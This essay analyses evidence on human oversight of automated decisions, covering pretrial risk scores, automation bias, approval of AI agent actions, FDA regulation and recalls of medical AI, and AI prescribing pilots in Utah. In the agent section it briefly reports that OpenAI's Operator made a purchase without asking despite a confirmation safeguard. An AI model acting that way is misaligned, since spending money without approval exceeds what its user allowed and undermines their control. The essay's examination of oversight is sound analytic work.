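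Rare errors are also harder to catch. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for a target object in a series of images. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. An experiment in which more than half of the suggestions are wrong may therefore overstate what share of errors people would catch at work, where errors could be much rarer.

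### A judge with and without risk scores

Many US courts use scores that estimate how likely an arrested person is to miss a court date or commit a crime before trial. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a randomized trial of one such tool, the Public Safety Assessment. It calculates its scores from nine factors covering the person's age and criminal history, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge can release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or demand cash bail. The researchers randomly assigned whether the judge saw the recommendation in each case. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyzes interim data from the trial on 1,891 first arrests.

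A judge's mistakes are hard to count because some of them can't be observed. If the judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the mistake is visible. But if the judge demands cash bail, nobody can observe whether that person would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond.

Random assignment gets around this problem. Let *g* be the share of arrested people who would commit no new crime if released on a signature bond. Because cases are assigned at random, *g* is the same, on average, in cases with and without scores. Let *T* be the share of arrested people whom the judge releases on a signature bond and who commit no new crime, and *F* the share released this way who do, also out of all arrested people. The share given unnecessary cash bail is then *g* − *T*, and the judge's total error rate is *F* + *g* − *T*. Nobody knows *g*, but it cancels out when researchers subtract one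 group's error rate from the other's.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group has 1,000 people. Without scores, the judge releases 740 on signature bonds, of whom 150 commit crimes and 590 do not. With scores, the judge releases 700, of whom 140 commit crimes and 560 do not. The judge therefore makes 10 fewer mistaken releases with scores but imposes cash bail unnecessarily on 30 more people, for a total of 20 more mistakes.

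In the actual trial, the scores changed the judge's decisions very little. The decisions matched the recommendations in about 70% of cases when the judge did not see them and 75.5% when the judge did. The judge demanded cash bail in about 25% of cases either way, and the error rate did not change significantly. The recommendations were considerably harsher, calling for cash bail in about 36% of cases. If the court had followed them automatically, it would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often, especially on non-white people. Llama 3, a language model the researchers tried in place of the score, was also too harsh.

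The judge therefore did best, and about equally well with or without the score. This ranking depends partly on how bad each kind of mistake is. Ben-Michael and colleagues could show that the judge alone was preferable to the score alone only if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. Below that ratio the data didn't settle the question, but the score alone didn't come out ahead at any ratio they tested. In the longer preprint of the study, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), the corresponding ratio for violent crime is 0.35.

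These results come from interim data from one county, and an average effect near zero can hide changes for particular groups. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect, but it found hints that the scores made the judge more lenient toward women and stricter toward men rated as risky.

Other courts have had similar experiences. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores, found that the scores have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions, with judges often overriding them. Studies comparing judges' predictions with those of algorithms have had mixed results. The tools are fairly weak and mostly use older statistical formulas. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, six pretrial tools scored between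 0.64 and 0.73. If a judge outperforms such a tool, that is little evidence that people could improve on a much better one.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also suggest why a human might help in one setting and do harm in another. An algorithm uses only recorded facts, while a judge can see things missing from the data, such as signs of remorse. The judge can also be misled by irrelevant things, such as the person's manner. In Dane County, the judge heard each case in person and could know much that the score left out. In the JRC experiment, the professionals saw only facts that the researchers had also made available to the systems, so they had little to add except their own preferences. A law that requires oversight would therefore do more good if it ensured that overseers had information the system lacks, for example by having the recruiter speak to the applicant.

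### Green's argument against relying on overseers

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, thinks lawmakers have relied on human oversight without checking whether it works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some prohibit machines from making certain decisions alone, some emphasize that officials may depart from the machine's advice, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require.

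His second argument is that requiring human oversight can do harm by helping flawed algorithms into use. A government agency that wants to use a controversial algorithm can answer critics by promising that an official will make the final decision. The promise makes the algorithm seem safe, so the agency adopts a tool it might otherwise have rejected. When the tool then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the official for failing to catch the mistake.

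Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all and to provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

In the Dane County trial, the score had no measurable effect on the judge's accuracy, so the county would have struggled to justify using it under Green's rule. But the judge was a safeguard against a harsh tool, so if the county had insisted on using the score anyway, removing the judge's discretion would have made matters worse. Green's proposal is most useful for deciding whether to adopt a system and less useful for the many systems that agencies already use.

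His rule would also hold new systems to a standard that existing practice has never had to meet. The JRC's professionals discriminated without any AI, and performed no better than chance. If an agency must prove that a new system works but not that its existing practice does, it may keep a worse process because it is older. A fair version of the rule would compare the proposed arrangement with the current one. It would also need to define what counts as evidence, since a vendor could easily produce a short experiment in which more than half of the outputs are wrong and reviewers look useful.

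The main reply to Green is that a human decision-maker can be worth having for reasons other than accuracy. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price treat correcting errors as only one of several roles for a person in an automated process. Others include respecting the dignity of the people affected and giving them someone to hold responsible. Someone refused a state benefit may reasonably want a person to have considered the case, even if a machine would have been slightly more accurate.

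This is a good reason to want a human, but only if that person really considers the case. Similarly, the argument from responsibility holds only if the official had the time, information and power to decide otherwise. If not, blaming the official is unfair, and the rule protects the agency by shifting blame to the official.

The evidence counts less against a right to contest decisions than against routine checking, because appeals change which cases the reviewer sees and what the reviewer knows about them. In an invented example, a system makes 10,000 decisions, of which 500 are wrong, and 400 people appeal. People tend to appeal when something has gone wrong, so 200 of the appealed decisions are errors. They also bring new facts, such as a missing document, which help the reviewer correct 60% of these errors while wrongly overturning 10% of the correct decisions. The appeals remove 120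 errors and add 20, leaving 400. Appeals have an advantage over routine checking as long as the error rate is higher among appealed decisions than among all decisions and the appeals supply new information. They don't help people who don't know that a machine was involved or don't have time to complain, and they don't catch errors in a person's favor.

### Remedies for weak oversight

If people are poor overseers by default, a legislature might require measures that make them better. Researchers have tested several, with mostly disappointing results.

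Offering a bonus had no meaningful effect on accuracy in the emissions experiment. Beck and colleagues offered half of the participants £0.75, on top of a payment of £1.95, if they finished in the most accurate 10%. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, or the participants may already have been doing their best. A bonus also wouldn't teach the rules for valid figures to participants who didn't understand them.

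Planting errors at the start didn't help either. Half of the participants saw three wrong suggestions first and the other half saw three correct ones, and both groups did about equally well afterward. This is weak evidence against planting known errors throughout the working day to keep reviewers from getting used to finding nothing. Wolfe's results on rare targets suggest that this could work, but it would take reviewers' time away from real cases.

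Participants rejected fewer suggestions when disagreeing took more work. Beck and colleagues required some participants to supply the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. This group missed more errors but also overruled fewer correct answers. Accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for other factors. The result is a reason for caution about requiring overseers to record why they override a system, a popular idea that the JRC report also recommends in a mild form. The records would help an employer find biased overrides, but if only overrides require paperwork, a busy reviewer will be tempted to agree. A fairer rule would also require reasons for a random sample of approvals.

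Explanations are a common legal requirement, and the professionals in the JRC's experiment had fairly detailed ones. They could see, for example, that the discriminatory system had given a man a higher grade because he was a man. They still followed that system as often as the fair one, so the explanations weren't enough to make them overrule it more often. Every professional with a system saw explanations, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done worse without them.

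Making people think before they see the advice is more promising. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ordinary explanations with designs that interrupt the habit of agreeing, such as asking for the person's own decision first. In an experiment with 199 people, participants followed wrong advice less often with these designs. But they rated the most helpful designs worst, so an employer that lets its staff choose would probably end up with a less effective one. Deciding first also takes longer, which removes part of the reason for buying the system.

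There is less evidence on training. In the résumé experiment, Wilson and colleagues found that people who first took a test of their unconscious associations were 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit common stereotypes about race and status. But a short test before the task is very different from a yearly course, and the effect might fade by the next day. In *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the EU Policy Lab, the JRC team behind the hiring and lending study, recommends training, clear guidelines and giving decision-makers data on their own performance, but its experiment didn't test any of these measures.

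An employer could also choose its overseers more carefully. In the emissions experiment, people with a negative view of AI rejected more correct suggestions than those who liked it, but they also caught more errors and were more accurate overall. However, four of the seven suggestions were wrong, which gave skeptics a large advantage. With a system that is right 95% of the time, the same skepticism could easily do more harm than good.

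The Dane County researchers also tried to improve the pairing of judge and tool by working out in which cases the judge should see the score. The best rule they found would show it only for people with many risk factors, and would reduce the error rate by only about one percentage point compared with never showing it.

### When the system is an agent

In all of these experiments, the person judged one output at a time. An AI agent may take hundreds of actions to complete a task, and its user is usually the only person who can stop it. The user can either approve every action in advance or let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong.

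Having a user approve every action soon becomes impractical. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, one of them harmful, and its user spends 15 seconds reviewing each. The review takes 50 minutes, which may be longer than doing the task by hand. If the user wrongly stops 3% of the harmless actions, the agent will be interrupted needlessly about six times on average, and the chance of no needless interruptions is only about 0.2%. If the user catches 40% of harmful actions, the harmful one still has a 60% chance of going through.

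In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic studied how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. New users automatically approved all of the agent's actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had apparently moved from approving each step to watching for problems. This could be a sensible use of their attention, but the number of interruptions doesn't measure how many harmful actions they stopped or missed.

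A law that required approval of every action would therefore probably lead users to approve many actions without checking them. It would be more useful to require approval only for actions that are costly or hard to undo, such as spending money or deleting files. If 5 of the 200 actions fall into that group, the user can spend two minutes on each and finish in ten. This works only if the agent reliably recognizes those actions. OpenAI's Operator had such a safeguard and still bought the eggs without asking.

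Some harm also comes from combinations of actions that each look harmless. An agent might copy customer records into a shared folder for a colleague, and an hour later make the folder public to publish a brochure. A user who sees one request at a time has no obvious reason to refuse either.

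## Testing of medical AI before sale in the United States, and later recalls

Testing a system before sale can catch faults without relying on the user's attention. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized AI-enabled medical devices since 1995, so researchers can study what happened after sale. Companies have recalled devices without reported clinical studies more often than devices with them, but this doesn't prove that requiring such studies would prevent injuries. In January 2026 the FDA widened an exemption from review for software whose advice a clinician can check.

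### Three routes to market

The evidence a company needs before selling a device depends mainly on the device's risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. Most AI devices count as moderate-risk and go through an easier process called 510(k) clearance, in which the company has to show that its device's intended use, technology and tested performance make it "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market.

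The maker of software that detects bleeding in head scans, for example, could name an older product with the same purpose and show that its own performs about as well on stored scans. It would not have to test the software on new patients or find out whether they recover better. The older product may have entered the market the same way, so several products in a row can reach hospitals before anyone measures their effect on patients.

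The de novo route is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no equivalent on the market. The company must show that known precautions are enough to make the device safe and effective. This may require clinical data, but it doesn't always require a trial. Other companies can then use the device as the comparison when they seek 510(k) clearance for their own devices.

The Congressional Research Service counted about 1,450 authorized AI devices in June 2026, and *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) put the number at over 1,600 in September. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials that followed patients forward in time. Only three devices had studies of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. The search could have missed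 trials registered under another product name, but even if ten times as many devices had outcome studies, they would make up about 2% of the total.

### Advice that a clinician can check

US law exempts some medical software from FDA review and lets review by a health professional take the place of testing before sale. In 2016 Congress excluded software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The software must not analyze medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from medical information, such as lab results and treatment guidelines. It must advise a health professional, not a patient. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for its advice, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on the software.

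The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions on January 6, 2026, and replaced it with another version on January 29. The law firm Covington explains that under the 2022 guidance, software had to offer a list of options to qualify. The FDA now does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that makes a single recommendation, if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate". One of its examples is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

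Some risk scores can also avoid FDA review, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) points out. For instance, software can estimate a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking and test results without review. Software that predicts a heart attack within the next 24 hours still needs review, because the FDA thinks a clinician who has to act quickly is unlikely to have time to check the advice.

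Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, presented the changes as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation", according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026). The agency published them without first asking for public comment. Covington doesn't consider them a fundamental deregulatory shift. That seems right for most of the AI devices the FDA has authorized so far, since the majority are in radiology and software that analyzes scans is still regulated as a device.

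The change could still weaken human review of the software it does cover. Doctors have to choose when software lists five possible antibiotics, but they can simply accept a single recommendation. The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on, how it performed in clinical studies and which information about the patient is missing. But the guidance isn't binding, and it suggests usability tests only "in some cases". Companies don't have to measure how many wrong recommendations clinicians catch, even though the exemption depends on clinicians catching them. The EU's Article 14 has the same weakness if companies can comply by completing a checklist.

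The exemption also removes some of the evidence needed to judge its effects. Makers of medical devices must report certain injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, but this duty doesn't cover software that isn't legally a device. If an exempt program regularly recommends the wrong drug, the mistakes may never appear in the FDA's records.

### Recalls and missing clinical studies

Better records exist for regulated devices. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). The study counted a recall once for each device affected, so a single fault could count several times. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 events, and delays or loss of function for 44.

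The risk of a first recall seems to be highest soon after clearance. Lee and colleagues estimated that about 3.4% of devices were first recalled within a year of clearance, another 3.1% in the next two years and another 1.7% in the two years after that. These estimates account for many of the devices being too new to have had a late recall. About 43% of the recall events came within a year of clearance, but that figure isn't adjusted for this, so it overstates how early faults appear.

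The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation as for devices with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). They were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies as for devices from other companies (2.4 to 14.6). Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for about 92% of the recall events.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices that the FDA had authorized by August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them. The study isn't an independent check on the first one because both used the same FDA list, but it analyzes the data differently, estimating how soon a recall came and adjusting for more than 30 factors. The last column of the table gives the estimated risk for a typical radiology device that combines software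 with hardware and has no reported problems.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Estimated risk of recall within a year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) | 3.7% (1.2–12.7%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) | 4.9% (1.6–16.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) | 5.4% (1.6–19.2%) |

Companies recalled devices without a study three times as often as devices with one, but the adjusted difference is much smaller and very uncertain. A hazard ratio compares the rates at which two groups of devices are recalled over time, with 1 meaning no difference. The ratio for devices with missing information, compared with those that had a study, was 1.39 (95% interval 0.84 to 3.52). Ren and colleagues call this an increased risk because they accepted any result with at least an 80% probability of being above 1. By the more usual 95% standard, it is unclear whether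 the risk is higher.

Combining software with hardware was a much stronger factor. Companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combined the two and 2.1% of stand-alone software, with a hazard ratio of 4.45 (1.92 to 10.66). Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for this, so hardware faults could explain part of the link they found between recalls and missing validation. Ren and colleagues didn't adjust for whether the maker was publicly traded, which was the strongest factor in the earlier study.

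Their adjustments may also hide some of the benefit of testing, because they included problems that users and manufacturers had reported after sale, such as wrong outputs. If a clinical study prevents recalls by preventing these problems, adjusting for them removes part of its effect. The method is also designed to pull weak estimates toward no effect. The true link could therefore be stronger than 1.39 suggests, but these data can't show by how much.

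### From recalls to injuries

Tinglong Dai, one of Lee's co-authors, told MedTech Dive that the lack of required clinical studies is "one of the most important drivers of the recalls". Neither study can support a causal claim that strong. Recalls are also only a proxy for injuries, since a device can injure patients for years without being recalled if the company never looks for faults.

Recalls also depend on how widely hospitals use a device. Suppose two hypothetical scan readers have the same fault, which appears in one scan in 50,000. Hospitals run 5,000 scans a year through the first and 500,000 through the second. The fault would be expected to appear once in ten years in the first and ten times a year in the second, so the second is far more likely to be recalled, although it is no more dangerous per scan. This could explain why publicly traded companies, which tend to be larger and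 sell more, had so many recalls. Neither study adjusted for the number of patients each device served.

Companies also choose which devices to test. A careful company might run a clinical study and also write better software, in which case its devices would have had fewer recalls even without the study. But if companies mainly test the devices that worry them most, testing would look less useful than it is.

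The information about clinical studies is also poor. Both research teams relied on public summaries, so a company that ran a good study but didn't publish it would count as having none. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025), which supplied the later study's data, found that 13 of the 43 recalled devices had a reported clinical study. Only four of those 13 came with details of the study's design. In *PROACTIVE-AI* (2026), a model for predicting recalls, the number of patients in clinical trials was the best predictor, but the model uses Lee's data, so it has the same problems.

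### How to test a testing rule

A trial that shows whether one device helps patients can't show whether requiring trials for all devices reduces harm. To test that, the FDA could introduce the requirement in stages and choose at random which types of device it covers first. Researchers would compare injuries and missed diagnoses per 10,000 patients between the types covered early and those not yet covered. They would also have to count patients who went without a useful device because its maker was still running a trial or had given up, since otherwise a rule that kept every product off the market would appear safe.

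Such a study would have to be very large. Suppose one use in 10,000 causes a serious injury and the requirement would prevent 30% of these injuries. Researchers would need roughly 1.5 million uses in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if a few bad devices caused most of the injuries. Hospitals could supply that many uses of common scan-reading software, but only if they recorded when staff used it and what happened to the patient.

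If lawmakers won't accept a lottery, researchers can compare device types before and after the FDA changes the rules for some of them. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) did this for established devices that the FDA moved to a lower risk class, comparing their change in serious adverse events with the change for similar devices whose class stayed the same. This comparison can give evidence that the reclassification caused a difference if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Rogers found no sign of different trends before the changes.

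When the FDA moved devices from the high-risk to the moderate-risk class, which usually replaced premarket approval with 510(k) clearance, serious adverse events rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant. When it moved devices from the moderate-risk to the low-risk class, serious adverse events fell significantly. These results are much better evidence of a rule's effect than the recall studies, and they weaken the assumption that stricter review always means fewer injuries.

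But the devices were established products such as soft contact lenses and ventilator tubing, whose faults engineers understood fairly well. Rogers also finds that easing the rules while companies are still discovering how a device fails may raise risk. Many AI devices are probably still at that stage, and their software can change every few months.

### The case for lighter rules, and clearance that expires

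FDA review is expensive. A 2010 survey of 204 mostly early-stage firms, cited by Rogers, found that meeting FDA requirements cost an average of $24 million for 510(k) clearance and $75 million for premarket approval. Clearance also delayed sales by ten months on average. The figures are old and self-reported, but requiring trials would clearly add to the cost. Rogers found that moving devices from the high-risk to the moderate-risk class increased patents and FDA submissions by 140–315%, with especially large gains among smaller and less experienced firms.

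Delay can also harm patients. If an AI tool for reading scans would save 120 lives a year, delaying it by ten months would result in 100 preventable deaths. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment, though it accepts that rules can be too loose as well as too strict.

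Frequent updates are another difficulty, because the FDA reviews one version of a device and generally requires a new submission for major changes. A company that improves its software four times a year can't run a two-year trial of every version. Congress partly solved this in 2022 by letting a company file a plan that describes future changes and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission.

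The argument about delay is strongest for devices that have already shown a benefit in patients. Nobody knows how many lives most medical AI devices save, because so few companies have measured it. Delaying a scan reader causes no deaths if the device is useless, and saves lives if it is harmful.

One compromise is to let companies sell a device before they have confirming data, but make the clearance temporary. Lee and colleagues propose clearances that lapse unless the company supplies that data. Dai suggested that the FDA might revoke a clearance after five years if the device has no public clinical data, validation after sale or other proof that it works in practice. Temporary clearances would reduce the delay before sale and give companies a reason to collect data on real patients, including the effects of updates.

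However, five years is too long if the aim is to catch early faults. By Lee's estimates, about 8.2% of devices are recalled within five years, and roughly four-fifths of those are first recalled within three years. A better rule might let a company sell to a limited number of hospitals at first, then require results after a year or two before wider sale. The FDA would also have to be willing to withdraw software that hospitals depended on. It may need new powers to do this, and Congress has asked it to identify any legal changes it needs to oversee AI devices after sale.

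Generative AI makes these choices more urgent, because a medical chatbot can give different answers in different settings and invent facts. The Congressional Research Service reported in June that the FDA did not appear to have authorized any generative AI device. In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate such devices before sale and monitor them afterward, and it received hundreds, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

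### How approval affects lawsuits

The route a device takes to market also affects whether an injured patient can sue its maker. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that premarket approval blocks many claims under state law. The FDA approves a particular design and label, so a state jury that found them unsafe would in effect be imposing a different requirement. Approval therefore partly shields the company from liability, as some states have proposed doing for AI developers, but the company has to produce clinical evidence to get approval.

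Clearance under 510(k) generally gives no such protection, because the FDA mainly compares the device with an older one. Rogers notes that many cleared devices had substantial protection in the 1990s and some still do, but patients can generally sue the makers of most AI devices. Makers of exempt software have no FDA approval to rely on, and Arnold & Porter expects liability for malfunctions and misread results to remain an important issue for them.

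Rogers thinks lawsuits help explain why serious adverse events fell after the FDA moved devices into the low-risk class. The devices' makers lost a legal defense based on FDA compliance, so they had more reason to prevent injuries. The improvement was concentrated among larger firms, which fits this explanation because a small firm can go bankrupt instead of paying large damages.

This is some reason to think lighter review of AI could be safe if companies remained liable, but lawsuits may be a weaker threat to software makers than to makers of ventilator tubing. A patient who gets the wrong antibiotic may never learn that software recommended it, and the doctor who accepted the recommendation is a more obvious person to sue.

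## Doctors as the required check on medical AI

The FDA exempts software whose advice clinicians can review, on the assumption that they will check it. Some states require this check. California requires a licensed professional to decide when an insurer refuses care. Utah requires doctors to review an AI system's prescriptions, though less often as the system proves reliable. In experiments, doctors have often followed bad advice from software. But in a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists using AI found more breast cancers than those working without it, and did far fewer scan readings.

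### Insurance refusals in California

Health insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they pay for it, and some use software to help. *California SB 1120* (2024) bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to judge the clinical issue, must make that decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history. If the insurer refuses, it must give the treating doctor the name and direct phone number of the professional responsible. The California Medical Association, which represents about 50,000 doctors, sponsored the bill, according to the California State Senate. Arizona passed a similar law in 2025.

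The California law focuses on refusals, which makes sense because a wrong refusal can harm patients' health, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money. An insurer's staff can approve a request without a doctor. It is less clear whether software can do so alone, since one sentence of the law reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for professionals.

SB 1120 sets no minimum time for the professional to spend on a case. In 2023 ProPublica reported, in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of an algorithm, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. A doctor who worked like that today would break the law, which requires a review of the patient's circumstances, but the refusal letter would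 look the same as a careful doctor's. Regulators may inspect the software, but they would probably learn more from logs of how long each reviewer had the file open.

Nobody appears to have measured whether the law has reduced wrongful refusals. California patients can ask outside doctors to reconsider a refusal through an independent medical review. Researchers could check whether these doctors overturned a smaller share of refusals after the law took effect in January 2025. They would need to compare insurers that use AI with insurers that don't, and the figures would omit patients who never appealed.

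### Utah's AI prescriptions

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive state rules for one company for up to 12 months, and can extend the waiver twice, to find out whether the rules should change. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which its app prescribes acne treatment to adults without a doctor's visit. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces, and the app chooses from a short list of topical treatments. It can't prescribe pills, and it blocks or refers severe cases, pregnant patients and others at higher risk.

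ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), citing the company's announcement, describes three stages of decreasing oversight. For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, the app prescribes directly to up to 500 patients, and a doctor reviews every case afterward, at least weekly. In the third, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, plus any case with a side effect or a referral to a human. To advance, the company needs 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and written permission from the state.

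The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives much the same account and adds that after a severe adverse event, a doctor must again review every prescription. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a looser arrangement, with review by one doctor in the first stage and review of a weekly sample in the last.

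In an older pilot, people in Utah have been able to renew about 190 medicines since January 2026 through an AI service called Doctronic, for $4 each. The company's doctors review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the pharmacy receives them and the next 1,000 afterward, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an essay by a physician. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which the state had not consulted beforehand, recommended suspending the pilot immediately. The state refused the next day. Officials argued in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was already safe because a doctor still reviewed every refill. That answers the board's concern about the pilot as it ran in April but gives little reassurance about the later phases, when doctors review refills afterward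 or only sample them.

Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. The FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene in the refill pilot, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Speaking to ASCO AI in Oncology, the law professor Sara Gerke asked whether the acne app is a medical device that needed FDA review before its pilot began.

### Doctors given wrong advice

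A doctor's approval protects a patient only if the doctor notices when the software is wrong. Bauer cites a knee study as evidence that doctors often miss these errors. In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (2023), Wang, Ding and colleagues asked 40 clinicians to look for torn ligaments on 200 MRI scans, once with AI and once without. This crossover design keeps differences in skill between clinicians from distorting the comparison. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors that clinicians made with AI.

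The clinicians' accuracy rose from 87.2% without AI to 96.4% with it. In 1,000 readings, they would make about 128 errors alone and 36 with AI. Of those 36, about 16 would come from automation bias. That share is large partly because so few other errors remained. Overall, the AI prevented far more errors than it caused. The study is therefore good evidence both that clinicians don't reliably catch a system's mistakes and that they were more accurate with the AI.

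Results are much worse when researchers plant the errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with a suggested diagnostic category for each, supposedly from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists' accuracy still fell from 82% to 46% when the suggestion was wrong.

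Language models can mislead doctors too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, reports a randomized trial in Pakistan that gave 44 physicians six written cases and recommendations from ChatGPT. One group saw only correct recommendations, and the other saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

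These physicians had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. This is discouraging for laws that rely on training, such as the EU's AI Act. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show how much worse untrained physicians would have done. It also had no group working without AI. The result covers only cases where the AI gives bad advice, and the trial didn't measure how common those would be.

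Working conditions probably also matter. In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) discusses software that counts abnormal cells in bone marrow to diagnose a blood cancer. Pathologists who do this work are short of time, the task is hard, and a validated system carries authority. Gitau argues that automation bias is most dangerous when these conditions coincide. Hospitals usually buy the software for these same reasons, so they are most likely to ask doctors to check AI under the conditions that make checking hardest.

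### The Swedish mammography trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard or to a workflow in which an AI system first scored the images from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read images scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas in the higher-risk images. Radiologists still decided whether to call a woman back for more tests.

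Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading without AI in the MASAI study* (2026). Their main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening. Harm from trusting a low AI score too much would show up in these cases. The figures on workload, detection and false alarms come from an earlier report on the trial by Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025).

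| Result | AI and radiologists | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women called back who did not have cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

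In the trial, radiologists using AI did 44% less reading and found more cancers, with almost no extra false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the uncertainty ranges from 35% lower to 18% higher. This result shows that the new workflow was not more than 20% worse, which was the trial's aim, but it does not establish that the workflow prevents interval cancers. The trial has not measured deaths.

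Several features of the workflow may explain why it did so much better than the planted-error experiments would suggest. The AI directed the second radiologist to the images most likely to show cancer, where a second reading can find the most. Radiologists also examined the images themselves rather than just approving a recommendation. And a mistaken callback usually leads to another scan, which is unpleasant but much less harmful than a missed cancer. The trial tested these features together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The quality of the software matters too, since Dratsch's radiologists worked with an "AI" whose errors the researchers had planted.

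The trial took place in one part of Sweden with one AI product, and clinics with less experienced radiologists might not get the same results. It also offers only limited support for a physician-review law, because the AI didn't screen any group of women alone and the trial therefore can't show how much the radiologists added. The results do count against rigid versions of such laws, since a statute that required two doctors to read every mammogram would have prohibited the workflow that found more cancers.

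### Losing the skill to check

Doctors can check an AI's work only while they can still do that work themselves. Gitau suggests that pathologists who hand routine samples to AI will see fewer cells themselves and gradually lose the ability to notice the AI's mistakes.

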